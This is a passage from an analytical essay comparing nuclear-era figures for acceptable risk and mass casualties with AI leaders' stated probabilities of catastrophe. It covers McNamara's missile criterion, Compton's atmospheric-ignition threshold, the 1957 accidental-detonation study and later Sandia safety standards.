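This treats the six as independent, though some might well have occurred together, such as a larger Soviet missile force and more reliable Soviet missiles. But Kaysen was right to ask how much insurance the country should buy against something so unlikely. The criterion could not be used to answer this, because it specified the damage but not how certain the planners had to be of inflicting it.

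Kaysen also noticed that the Pentagon's argument changed every year while the number of missiles hardly did. The main reason given for the force was to strike Soviet weapons in 1961, to limit damage to the United States in 1962, and assured destruction in 1963. The planned total of land- and submarine-based missiles in those years was 1,987, 2,163, and 1,972. Kaysen suspected that McNamara had picked the minimum the armed services would accept. He expected Enthoven to respond to his comments by changing "the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures".

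Even the figure of 1,000 Minutemen is older than the criterion. In the 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara recommended having 900 in underground silos and 100 mobile ones by 1967. Bundy's explanation for the figure is political. In a 1988 book that Krepon quotes, he wrote that McNamara chose "a number that Congress would find acceptably large" and could not have shown that it was strategically necessary. Bundy wrote this more than twenty years later, but Kaysen had guessed something similar at the time, and together their accounts are better evidence of how the number was chosen than the percentages are. The criterion gave McNamara a way to defend the number, mostly against people who wanted more missiles, but it probably wasn't how he chose it.

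### Deaths on the American side

All these percentages refer to Soviet citizens. Strategists also discussed how many of their own people they would be willing to lose, and the two kinds of figure are easy to confuse because both are in the tens of millions.

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, was the best-known writer on the subject. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he describes asking Americans how many of their own dead they would accept in order to retaliate for a Soviet attack on Western Europe. After about 15 minutes of discussion, most answers fell between 10 and 60 million, clustering towards the top. Nobody he considered serious would accept the loss of more than half the population. Kahn chose whom to ask rather than conducting a survey, and the discussion with him may have strongly influenced the answers.

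Kahn had a practical reason for asking. The United States had promised to defend its allies, but the promise was worth little if Soviet leaders believed that no American president would accept the consequences. Wang (2014) explains in *Herman Kahn and the Bomb* that if your enemy thinks you won't tolerate the deaths of, say, twenty million of your own citizens, "he has called your bluff". Kahn therefore wanted shelters and other defences that would reduce the possible losses to a level a president might risk. In a passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Its only 20 million killed …* (2004), he suggests that such measures might reduce casualties from 50 to 100 million to 2 to 20 million, and that the Soviet Union would then have to be more careful.

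The Pentagon was less tolerant of American losses. According to Kaysen's summary, the draft of August 1963 called 30 million American casualties unacceptably high and concluded that even 1,950 Minutemen and $80 billion of defences could not keep the number below that. The number of Soviet deaths required for deterrence that autumn was more than twice as large. If Soviet leaders had been as unwilling to lose their own people as the Pentagon was to lose Americans, a much smaller threat would have deterred them.

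Kahn's question is closer to the AI debate than the assured-destruction figure is, since a company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent is also talking about harm to its own side. But the people Kahn spoke to gave a maximum number of dead, while Amodei has given a probability without a maximum. The nuclear example of a maximum probability comes from how officials dealt with accidents.

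The Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (1964), a study of ways to save American lives, calculated how many Americans would survive at each level of spending. It did not set a maximum loss either. One case assumed a population of 210 million and 400 Soviet missiles hitting American cities, on top of a separate attack on military targets. The first two columns below give the results for fallout and blast shelters, and the other two come from comparing each row with the one above.

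| Spending on shelters | Population surviving | Extra survivors | Cost of each extra survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 percent | – | – |
| $0.07 billion | 38 percent | 16.8 million | About $4 |
| $5.8 billion | 52 percent | 29.4 million | About $195 |
| $16.2 billion | 58 percent | 12.6 million | About $825 |
| $22.4 billion | 60 percent | 4.2 million | About $1,480 |

Returns fall here too, this time in lives saved per dollar. Fallout shelters saved lives cheaply, and blast shelters did so at much greater cost. Beyond $5.8 billion, the analysts preferred missile defences, which saved about as many people per dollar as further shelters and also protected industry. They could work out how best to divide any given budget, but called its size "a matter of judgment". The study does not identify a point at which the remaining deaths become acceptable. A government that stops at $5.8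 billion has in effect declined to pay $825 to save one more person, without ever having to say so.

The Soviet Union could also offset part of the benefit of extra spending. In a 1965 memorandum, McNamara estimated that under the existing programme, a Soviet first strike in 1975 would kill 130 to 135 million Americans. Spending an extra $35.7 billion, including on missile defences for 47 cities, would reduce this to 50 to 80 million. If the Soviet Union responded by building more missiles, 75 to 100 million would die under a programme with the same city defences, and the Soviet response would probably cost less than the defences. This is a large part of why McNamara thought it infeasible to keep American deaths very low.

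### Routine figures and the demand for more weapons

By the time McNamara settled on his criterion, estimates of mass death were a normal part of American planning. The National Security Archive describes an earlier report which estimated that 196 million of the Soviet bloc's 952 million people would be dead after thirty days, and found that "the balance of strength would be on the side of the United States". *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, February 1962) lists the dead in a Soviet first strike on both military bases and cities as 75 million in the United States, 115 million in Western Europe and 65 million in the Soviet Union. With fifteen minutes' warning for the West, the Soviet figure rises to 75 million and the other two stay the same.

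Officials compared such figures as they would compare the range of two aircraft. This shows that killing tens of millions of people had become a figure they could put in a table and use to compare budgets, and in that sense the critics of the criterion are right. We can't tell from this whether the officials had become numb to what the figures meant.

The same habit of treating deaths as output also gave McNamara his best argument against buying weapons, one he could not have made otherwise. In the memorandum of December 1964 he calculated that the planned missiles, fired at cities after a Soviet first strike, could kill 105 million people. Adding the bombers would increase deaths "by only 10 to 15 million". McNamara was explaining why the United States did not need a big bomber force for this purpose, and he went on to reject the new bomber the Air Force wanted. A hundred of those bombers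 could threaten 150 Soviet cities for between $6 billion and $7.2 billion over five years, whereas 540 Minuteman missiles could do it for $2.6 billion.

McNamara's choice to count cities mattered because the Soviet Union could not easily build more of them. By contrast, as Krepon notes, the more weapons the United States aimed at Soviet forces, the more military targets it could expect the Soviet Union to build. McNamara's 1961 memorandum shows how much the choice of target affected the case for buying more weapons. The armed services wanted forces that would cost about $10 billion more than his over five years. Under his middle assumptions for 1967, both forces would kill at least 32 percent of the Soviet population, so the extra money bought no additional deaths. But it raised the share of protected Soviet missile sites destroyed from 7 to 25 percent, which gave planners a reason to keep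 buying if they cared about more than assured destruction.

Other officials used the criterion to ask for less than McNamara did. Gordon pointed out in December 1963 that American forces would meet it under expected conditions, killing half the Soviet population, even with no Minutemen. With 950 Minutemen, they would nearly meet it under pessimistic conditions. He proposed slowing the programme to save $571 million in new spending authority, but he left the eventual goal at 1,200 and listed as one objection that Congress and the public might not accept a budget without a further build-up.

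Krepon quotes Bundy as saying the Air Force wanted anywhere from 2,400 to 10,000 missiles. In November 1965 the services proposed spending $50.5 billion on strategic forces over five years, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. He would have shown some of that restraint without the criterion, since he was already citing falling returns in 1961, when the main purpose of the force was still to strike Soviet weapons. But the criterion meant that once the forces met it, anyone who wanted more had to find another reason. A stated probability of AI catastrophe puts no such burden on a company that wants to keep building.

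Even so, the ceiling was loose. McNamara said in 1967 that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, though 400 delivered weapons would do the damage he described. He needed some surplus to allow for a surprise attack and for missiles that failed, but in 1965 he had described the approved missile forces as "much more than barely adequate". The limit of 1,000 Minutemen also applied to missiles, not warheads. For the 1968 budget McNamara kept that limit but planned to fit 400 of the missiles with several warheads each, aimed at separate targets, as a hedge against Soviet defences. Demands for new weapons also continued. At a meeting with Johnson in December 1966, McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff still disagreed about missile defence, a new bomber and a new long-range missile, according to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966).

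## Nuclear figures that set an acceptable probability

McNamara's criterion was a number of deaths that American planners wanted to be able to cause. A stated probability of AI catastrophe is more like a figure for something nobody wanted, such as the first atomic test destroying the world or an American bomb exploding by accident at home. In both cases, there is some record of someone naming the highest chance they would accept. The record for the atomic test is a magazine story that may not be true, and the record for accidental explosions is a military study that includes most of its arithmetic.

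### The threshold for igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists working on atomic weapons at Berkeley what would happen to the air if a bomb exploded in it. A bomb might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, which would release energy. If each fusion helped to start others, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, another member of the group, recalled that J. Robert Oppenheimer called this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton.

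The novelist Pearl Buck made Compton's threshold public in 1959, in a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage, in which Compton says he would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". Buck wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued.

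If she was right, Compton had a true limit, which would have stopped the work. He had also considered what stopping might cost. "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis", he told her, than to risk ending mankind. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, the threshold allowed some 7,000 expected deaths:

0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 ≈ 6,900

Hubinger's 10 percent for extinction is more than 30,000 times higher than Compton's maximum.

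The story has several weaknesses. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, but Buck's figure was three in one million, which is nine times higher. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) notes that a newspaper made the same error. Buck's two quotations are also hard to reconcile, because a man who would rather accept Nazi rule than "run the chance" of ending mankind should not have accepted three chances in a million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's quotes repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

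Bethe rejected the idea of a threshold. When the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In the 1991 interview he added that Compton had never seen his calculations, or the much better ones that followed. One way to reconcile the accounts is that Compton may have thought of ignition as a small risk he was prepared to run, while the physicists who did the calculations thought there was no risk. At the first test, Bethe worried only that a part he had helped to design would fail.

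The calculations support Bethe. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote them up in 1946. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would radiate away, and wherever they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. The losses were larger at every temperature they considered, though by only about 60 percent at the highest temperatures. This result is a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, and it cannot be converted into a probability such as three in a million.

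Yet the three physicists were less certain than Bethe later sounded. They ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and lacked good experiments to support it. In an article for the public the same year, Bethe (1946) called the concern "very well taken". Even when a calculation shows that an event is physically impossible, the calculation may be wrong. For a new calculation about conditions nobody had ever produced, the chance of error was probably higher than three in a million. If Compton's number measured anything, it was this chance of error, which nobody seems to have worked out.

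The further work came thirty years after the first nuclear test, which would itself have shown whether the air ignited. After Dudley's article, the Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the analysis with modern computers, and its director reported the results to the government (Batzel, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, 1975). His staff assumed reaction rates far above the measured ones and a 375-megaton explosion. The reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5 percent to the energy of the bomb. In a model sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the form of hydrogen that fuses most easily there, they added about 0.006 percent. Batzel concluded that ignition was "completely impossible".

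In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that companies building superintelligence calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said. He hopes that agreement among several companies would create the political will for international safety rules. But Tegmark, unlike Compton, set no maximum, so a company could publish a high probability and keep building. The Los Alamos physicists also had equations for the process they feared, and could exaggerate each term to see whether the answer changed, whereas nobody has such equations for whether a superintelligent system would escape human control.

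### How many accidental explosions a country could accept

The second record is a secret study from October 1957, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons*. A "premature" is a nuclear explosion before the intended time. The study was never adopted as a rule. According to a notice at the front, it was published to exchange and stimulate ideas, and publication did not mean approval of its conclusions.

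The paper was meant to clear up confusion over the military's limits on accidental explosions. The requirements for new weapons already included such limits, but they varied without explanation, ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million for warheads in storage. They also covered only random component failures, not human error, which the author guessed was about ten times as likely to cause an explosion.

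To find a better basis, the author turned to a 1955 Army study, the only one that seemed to offer any logic for choosing a number. The Army's analysts listed the major American catastrophes of the previous fifty years and used the deaths and property damage in each to work out the size of nuclear explosion that would have done similar harm. They then drew a curve showing how often disasters of each size had occurred. They inferred that since the nation had survived these disasters, it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate.

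The 1957 study recognised an obvious problem with this. People tend to accept earthquakes and floods as tragic but unavoidable, but after a nuclear accident they would blame the "irresponsible" military and scientists, and political pressure might then hold back the weapons programme. The curve did not account for this reaction, or for the risk that an accident might look like an attack and provoke retaliation, or tempt an enemy to strike during the confusion.

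The Army's proposed peacetime limits were about a tenth of the disaster rate. Each limit covered the whole country and all weapons in a given range of explosive power, or yield. A kiloton is the explosive power of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

| Yield | Accidental explosions allowed per year | Chance of none in ten years | Chance printed in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
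| Above 10 megatons | 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) | 99.99 percent | 0.99 |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 0.00005 (1 in 20,000) | 99.95 percent | 0.99 |
| 100 kilotons to 1 megaton | 0.0003 (about 1 in 3,300) | 99.7 percent | 0.99 |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 0.002 (1 in 500) | 98.0 percent | 0.98 |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 0.008 (1 in 125) | 92.3 percent | 0.92 |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 0.05 (1 in 20) | 60.7 percent | 0.60 |

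The third column uses the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare events that happen independently of one another. If *λ* is the average number of events per year, the chance of none in *t* years is

P(none) = e^(−*λt*)

For weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons over ten years, this gives e^(−0.008 × 10) = e^(−0.08) ≈ 0.923. The printed figures are the same but truncated to two decimals.

The study doesn't add up the six yearly rates, which total about 0.06. A country that exactly met these limits would have had about a 45 percent chance (1 − e^(−0.604)) of at least one accidental nuclear explosion per decade, most likely from one of the smallest weapons.

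The author also thought that 60 percent was too low for the smallest weapons, and recommended a stricter limit for them. According to the disaster curve, the nation could survive such accidents, but the author did not accept this result after seeing what it meant over ten years. The author thus took initial limits from the analogy with floods and earthquakes, then used judgment to decide which to keep.

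A designer needs a figure for a single weapon, so the next step was to share the national limit among the stockpile:

probability per weapon = (explosions allowed per year × years in the stockpile) ÷ number of weapons

The study assumes that a weapon stays in the stockpile for ten years. Censors removed the number of weapons, but if there had been 1,000 weapons of 1 to 10 megatons, the acceptable probability for each over its life would have been 0.00005 × 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 2 million. A larger stockpile would have required a lower probability for each weapon.

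### Looser limits for weapons kept ready

For weapons loaded on aircraft or mounted on launchers, the author accepted accident rates about ten times higher, equal to the full rate of natural disasters. A nation that wanted to be able to retaliate "must accept some degree of risk". Because the author also assumed that a tenth of the stockpile would be in this condition, each ready weapon could be about 100 times as dangerous as a stored one.

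In the first results, the chance of no accident in ten years was 82 percent for weapons of 10 to 100 kilotons and zero, to two decimal places, for those below 1 kiloton. The author again found the figures for the smaller weapons too low and tightened the limits, which raised the chance to 78 percent for weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons and 95 percent for those below 1 kiloton. Later accounts have repeated the first results. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, reports that under the study a ready atomic bomb had a 100 percent probability of going off each decade, but that figure was an intermediate result that the author rejected.

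The final recommendation was a design goal of less than a 1 in 10 million chance of an unintended explosion per weapon over its life, counting every cause from faulty parts to sabotage. But designers could use looser limits if meeting the goal would make a weapon "militarily unusable". Under those limits, a ready weapon above 10 kilotons could have a 1 in 50,000 chance of exploding by accident, which is 200 times the goal. The limit rose to 1 in 1,000 once a bomber crew had begun the drop sequence.

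The study therefore set the acceptable probability based partly on how dangerous an explosion would be and partly on how much the military wanted a working weapon. AI companies could likewise argue that the risk should be as low as possible without making the product useless. Unlike those companies, the author wrote down how much extra risk the need for the weapon could justify.

### Correcting a reconstruction of the limits

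The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the study under the Freedom of Information Act and gave a copy to Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, who put it online. In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman tried to work out where the limits came from, but said he did not necessarily agree with them.

He found a simple rule that roughly fits the table. The radius within which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds. A bomb ten times as powerful devastates 10^(2/3), or about 4.64, times the area. If deaths grow in proportion to the area, the acceptable number of explosions should fall by a factor of 4.64 from each row to the one with the next larger yield. The table's figures differ from this by at most a factor of about two and a half.

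Hellman then tried to work out how many deaths the Army's analysts had expected from the largest bombs. He estimated that natural disasters killed about 500 Americans a year, and assumed that the peacetime limits were meant to allow the same number of deaths:

500 ÷ 0.00001 = 50 million deaths per explosion

That was about a third of the US population. Hellman called the figure ridiculously high and suspected sloppy work.

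But he had used the wrong column. The study identifies the looser wartime rates with the actual rate of natural disasters, and says that the peacetime rates are about a tenth of that. For the largest bombs, the disaster rate is therefore about 1 in 10,000 a year:

500 ÷ 0.0001 = 5 million deaths per explosion

Five million is much more believable. Enthoven and Smith calculated that the first hundred one-megaton warheads would kill an average of 370,000 people each. Multiplying by 4.64 gives 1.7 million for a ten-megaton bomb, and the row also covers larger bombs. Their warheads were aimed at cities, so five million still looks too high for an accident at a typical airbase. The Army's analysts may have assumed a bad location, or counted property damage as well as deaths. The remaining error is much smaller than the one Hellman thought he had found.

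He was also puzzled that the chance of no accident was calculated over ten years, which he considered far too short. The author used ten years because that was the assumed stockpile life of a weapon. It is still fair to object that the country would keep nuclear weapons for longer than the life of a single weapon.

The mistake affects Hellman's next step, in which he applied the method to larger disasters. Accepting 500 deaths a year would allow a 1 in 200 yearly chance of terrorists destroying part of a city with a nuclear weapon and killing 100,000 Americans, or a 1 in 200,000 yearly chance of a nuclear war that killed 100 million. These limits use the full disaster rate, which the study reserved for wartime and ready weapons. Its peacetime standard would be ten times stricter, allowing a 1 in 2 million yearly chance of the war.

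Hellman also made the criterion sound firmer when he retold it. In the longer analysis, he grants that the 1957 study never explicitly compares expected deaths with those from natural disasters. In a short post for the Federation of American Scientists, he wrote that the study "required" accidents to kill no more people than natural disasters do. Someone who read only the post would probably mistake an unapproved study, partly reconstructed by guesswork, for a government standard.

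### Applying the method to AI

The same division gives a limit for an event that would kill everyone in the United States, which has about 340 million people:

500 ÷ 340,000,000 ≈ 0.0000015 per year

The limit is about 1.5 in a million a year. Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent over a decade, or 1.05 percent a year, is some 7,000 times higher. A less pessimistic estimate, the highest median in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 exercise, works out at about 0.06 percent a year, which is still roughly 400 times the limit.

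A 1.05 percent yearly chance of losing 340 million people comes to about 3.6 million expected deaths a year, more than the roughly 3 million Americans who die each year from all causes. To accept such a risk by the Army's reasoning, one would have to treat roughly twice the current death rate as a normal background rate.

These figures are only an illustration. The method fits extinction badly because it relies on the country's recovery from past disasters, and extinction would leave no one to recover. Even the limit for the largest bombs must have extended the curve well beyond any flood or earthquake on record, since the San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906 killed about 3,000 people. Hellman notes the argument that counting lives understates the loss in extinction, which would call for an even lower limit.

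A developer could object that the calculation leaves out AI's benefits. The disaster curve left out benefits too, but the study made a rough allowance for them by letting ready weapons have ten times as many accidents. The limit of 1.5 in a million already includes that allowance, because it uses the full disaster rate. Raising the limit to Hubinger's figure would take almost four more tenfold increases. Large enough benefits might justify that, but it would need an argument about the benefits themselves, which the 1957 method does not provide.

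### The stricter standards that followed

The military eventually adopted numerical standards, after several bad accidents. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 carrying two nuclear weapons broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb landed with little damage. Three of its four safety mechanisms had failed or been set off by the breakup and fall, and only a low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. McNamara had just become Secretary of Defense, and the story "scared the hell out of him", according to Schlosser's history, which Weaver quotes.

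Engineers and strategists had proposed remedies before Goldsboro. In the RAND report *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Iklé (1958) suggested adding locks to the weapons, along with sensors that would block a detonation outside the conditions of authorized use. But every added device could also stop a bomb from working when the military wanted it to, which is why the Army opposed new sensors on its missile warheads in the late 1950s. Meanwhile, officials told the public that an accidental explosion was "essentially impossible", a claim with far less support than Bethe's similar one about the atmosphere.

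By the late 1960s, agencies were calculating the risk in incompatible ways. Weaver writes that it was often unclear whether a probability applied to one weapon or all of them, and to a year or a lifetime. Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe have the same defect when they lack a deadline. In 1968 Carl Walske, the assistant to the Secretary of Defense for atomic energy, settled the matter for bombs by defining the event, the period and the conditions:

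| Situation | Highest acceptable probability of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before the arming signal | 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| An accident or other abnormal environment, before the arming signal | 1 in a million per accident |
| The conventional explosives go off at a single point, as they might in a crash | 1 in a million |

These are still essentially the American standards. The first covers only malfunctioning components, so it should be compared with the 1957 study's figures for components alone. Walske's standard is ten times stricter than the earlier figure of 1 in 100 million for the larger weapons in storage, and 2,000 times stricter than the 1 in 500,000 for ready weapons above 10 kilotons.

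Nobody could check such small probabilities by experience. A safety group at Sandia found that too few weapons had been through accidents to support useful statistics, and that a few lucky escapes were little guide to what would happen in the next fire or crash. When the engineers burned and crushed components in tests, circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and switches closed under impact. They displayed the wreckage to managers and visiting officials in what they called the "burned board room".

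They responded by redesigning the weapons so that the probability depended less on guessing what an accident would be like. Barriers keep stray electricity away from the detonators. A switch called a strong link lets the arming signal through only if it receives a complicated pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A weak link, such as a part that melts early in a fire, disables the bomb before the barriers can fail. If two such safety systems each fail once in a thousand accidents, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

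1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Independence between failures matters as much here as in Kaysen's calculation about six pieces of bad luck. One fire can damage two systems at once, and Weaver acknowledges that independence is harder to achieve in more complex weapons. But engineers can at least test each part separately. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, so AI researchers don't yet have the parts whose failure rates they would multiply.

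Even after 1968, the standard in practice applied mainly to new designs. Almost every weapon in the stockpile of the 1970s needed changes to fully meet the new safety principles, and both the military and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for them. They added the safety features one weapon type at a time, as they replaced or modernized older weapons, and in 1990 only half of the stockpile had them. For more than twenty years, the government had an acceptable probability but continued to deploy weapons without the features meant to guarantee it. An AI company could likewise adopt an acceptable probability and continue to deploy systems without the safeguards needed to meet it, unless the number came with a duty to stop.

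### Kennedy's odds of war

The highest well-known nuclear probability came with no acceptable maximum. Hellman reports in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. This is the nuclear figure most like Amodei's, because it is about as large and is also one leader's personal judgment of a disaster he was trying to avoid.

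Kennedy gave his estimate after the crisis, however, so it doesn't show what odds he had in mind while making decisions. He and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, followed by an invasion. After several days of secret discussion, he chose a naval quarantine instead. The quarantine still carried a large risk by his later estimate, but it was less dangerous than an attack.

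He may also have put the odds too low. The Soviet forces had battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba to use against an invasion, which Americans learned only in 1992. McNamara said afterwards that the Soviets would almost surely have used them on an invasion force. The captain of a Soviet submarine under attack by American destroyers also reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo, before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman suggests about a 25 percent chance that this encounter could have led to the torpedo's use.

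Hellman uses near misses like these to estimate the risk of a war that has never happened. He compares the method to studying the Concorde before its fatal crash in 2000. No Concorde had crashed before, but its tyres had failed far more often than those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst could have identified these first steps towards a crash before one happened. Hellman puts the risk of a major war from the failure of nuclear deterrence at around 1 percent a year, which would give a child born today a more-than-even chance of experiencing one. His estimate involves a lot of judgment, but others can dispute it one incident at a time, which they cannot do with a bare p(doom).

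One percent a year is 2,000 times the 1 in 200,000 that Hellman derived from the 1957 method. The Pentagon had set an acceptable probability of a bomb exploding in a burning aircraft, but when Hellman looked for earlier work on what chance of deterrence failing would be acceptable, he found almost none.

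## Testing whether a number made proceeding easier

Once someone has set a limit, outsiders can watch what happens when the risk exceeds it. If Compton really did set his maximum at three in a million, and the physicists had then calculated ten in a million, stopping the work would have shown that the number constrained him, while raising the maximum would have suggested normalization. A limit that is raised whenever the risk reaches it only reflects what people have already decided to accept. The military came close to raising its limit after 1968, when it kept its one-in-a-million standard but went on deploying weapons without the safety features needed to meet it. The looser rates for ready weapons in the 1957 study are a weaker example, because the author stated the exception openly and gave a reason for it.

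Amodei's 25 percent can't pass or fail such a test without a stated maximum. The nearest thing to a limit is a promise he made on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), he said the company would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe and will stay under human control. Outsiders can't see how confident Anthropic is, so they couldn't tell if it lowered that standard.

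If each new statement of the risk worried people less than the last, that would also be evidence of normalization. An equal or stronger reaction would be evidence against it. But people can become less worried because they stop believing the warning, which isn't the same as accepting a 25 percent risk.

The most direct evidence would be a decision-maker who defends going ahead by citing the number, such as by arguing that the risk was only 10 percent. McNamara did something similar when he used the damage criterion to defend his 1,000 Minutemen, but if he chose 1,000 for political reasons, the criterion made the decision easier to defend without making it easier to take. Amodei defends building AI by saying that Anthropic lowers the risk, not that 25 percent is small. No real company calls the collapse of civilization acceptable, which is why the news site Semafor could joke about it in September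 2026. *How do you price the end of the world?*, its list of made-up risk factors for an AI company's share offering, says that management considers the collapse "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission".

Even a clear case of any of these would not show whether the number caused the acceptance or only accompanied it. People who work on a dangerous technology tend to get used to it, and journalists ask these same people for estimates, so acceptance and estimates would appear together even if the estimates had no effect. A researcher would have to change the number and measure whether acceptance changes, or compare people who have heard the number with similar people who have not.

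### A year among defence analysts

The best-known account of people getting used to nuclear war is Carol Cohn's *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987). In the summer of 1984, Cohn was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy. The lecturers' calm appalled her, and she stayed for a year at the university's centre for defence technology and arms control to find out how they could think that way. She attended lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training. She reports that the more she talked in the analysts' language, "the less frightened" she was of nuclear war. She could discuss the weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn.

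She gives several reasons. The words were abstract, and mastering them felt like mastering the weapons. They also described war from the position of the weapons' users, never their victims. One of her examples is a magazine article about a world in which each missile carries a single warhead. Destroying one enemy silo takes about two warheads, so if each side had 1,000 missiles, an attacker who fired them all would destroy 500 and have none left. The article concluded that the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed". That is true of the number of missiles each side has left, but it leaves out the thousand nuclear explosions in the country that was attacked.

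When Cohn asked well-informed questions in ordinary English, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, so she gave up and used their jargon. Amodei likewise gave a figure for p(doom) after objecting to the term.

But Cohn's complaint is mostly about vocabulary, and a number of deaths can counteract that vocabulary. To show how the jargon hides its subject, she rewrites a sentence saying that "collateral damage could be limited" so that it says the explosions would cause the immediate mass murder of 10 million women, men and children. Only her plain version contains a figure. Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, writes that the analysts' language let them put off facing the deadly consequences. Someone who says there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone has at least named the consequence.

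She also became less afraid without coming to approve of the weapons. At the end of the year she still found American nuclear policy "desperately misguided", but she was asking different questions. She might get excited about a new strategic argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, and realize a day or two later that she had been looking for military reasons, as though the moral ones were not enough. She writes that people who learned the language began to sort weapons into good and bad ones and stopped asking whether to have them at all. This is good evidence that expert talk can move a debate from whether to proceed to how to proceed, but it is not evidence that anyone compared a risk with a maximum and found it acceptable.

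One person's year also can't show what caused the change. Cohn liked many of the analysts and found them charming and decent, so a year in their company might have calmed her whatever words they used. She also doubts that the language drove policy. She calls it an "ideological curtain" and says that it mostly served as "legitimation for political outcomes that have occurred for utterly different reasons". Kaysen had suspected much the same of the Pentagon's arguments for its missiles. If both are right, the figures had little effect on how many missiles the country bought. They may still have made it easier for the people in the offices to do the work, and Cohn thinks the language played a central part in that.

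### What the experiments on large death tolls measured

Unlike Cohn, psychologists can change a number and see how people's judgments change. The central experiments are in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997). In the first two studies, people judged measures that would save a fixed number of lives, while the total number at risk varied. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues put the choice as saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 or out of 250,000. People judged the rescue significantly more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk.

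The third study asked how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed amount of funding. The median answer rose from 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk to 100,000, about eleven times as many, when 290,000 were at risk.

The researchers called this psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses: a candle makes a large difference in a dark room and almost none in sunlight. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, explains it with a curve that rises steeply for the first lives and then flattens. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the felt loss from *N* deaths grew with the square root of *N*. The felt value of saving *n* people out of *N* would then be

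√*N* − √(*N* − *n*)

For 4,500 out of 11,000, this is 104.9 − 80.6 = 24.3, and for 4,500 out of 250,000, it is 500 − 495.5 = 4.5. Saving 4,500 people would therefore feel more than five times as valuable in the smaller disaster.

In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), Slovic makes the broader claim that people who would go to great lengths to rescue one victim often become "numbly indifferent" to somebody who is "one of many". The evidence for this is less consistent. *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026) reports that the brain responds less to larger numbers of endangered people in foreign countries. But *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) compared charitable appeals for one victim with appeals for many and found no difference in how well they worked.

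McNamara's remark that bombers would increase Soviet deaths "by only 10 to 15 million" sounds like numbing, and may have been, but the falling returns in his tables came from the size of the remaining towns. An analyst who felt every death equally would have drawn the same curve and had the same reason to reject the bomber.

These experiments fit AI even less well. They varied the number of people in danger, whereas stated probabilities of extinction vary the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone. The effect may also come partly from proportions, since saving 4,500 people saves 41 percent of a group of 11,000 but less than 2 percent of a group of 250,000. If people prefer to save a larger share of those at risk, they should care a great deal about preventing extinction, which would save everyone.

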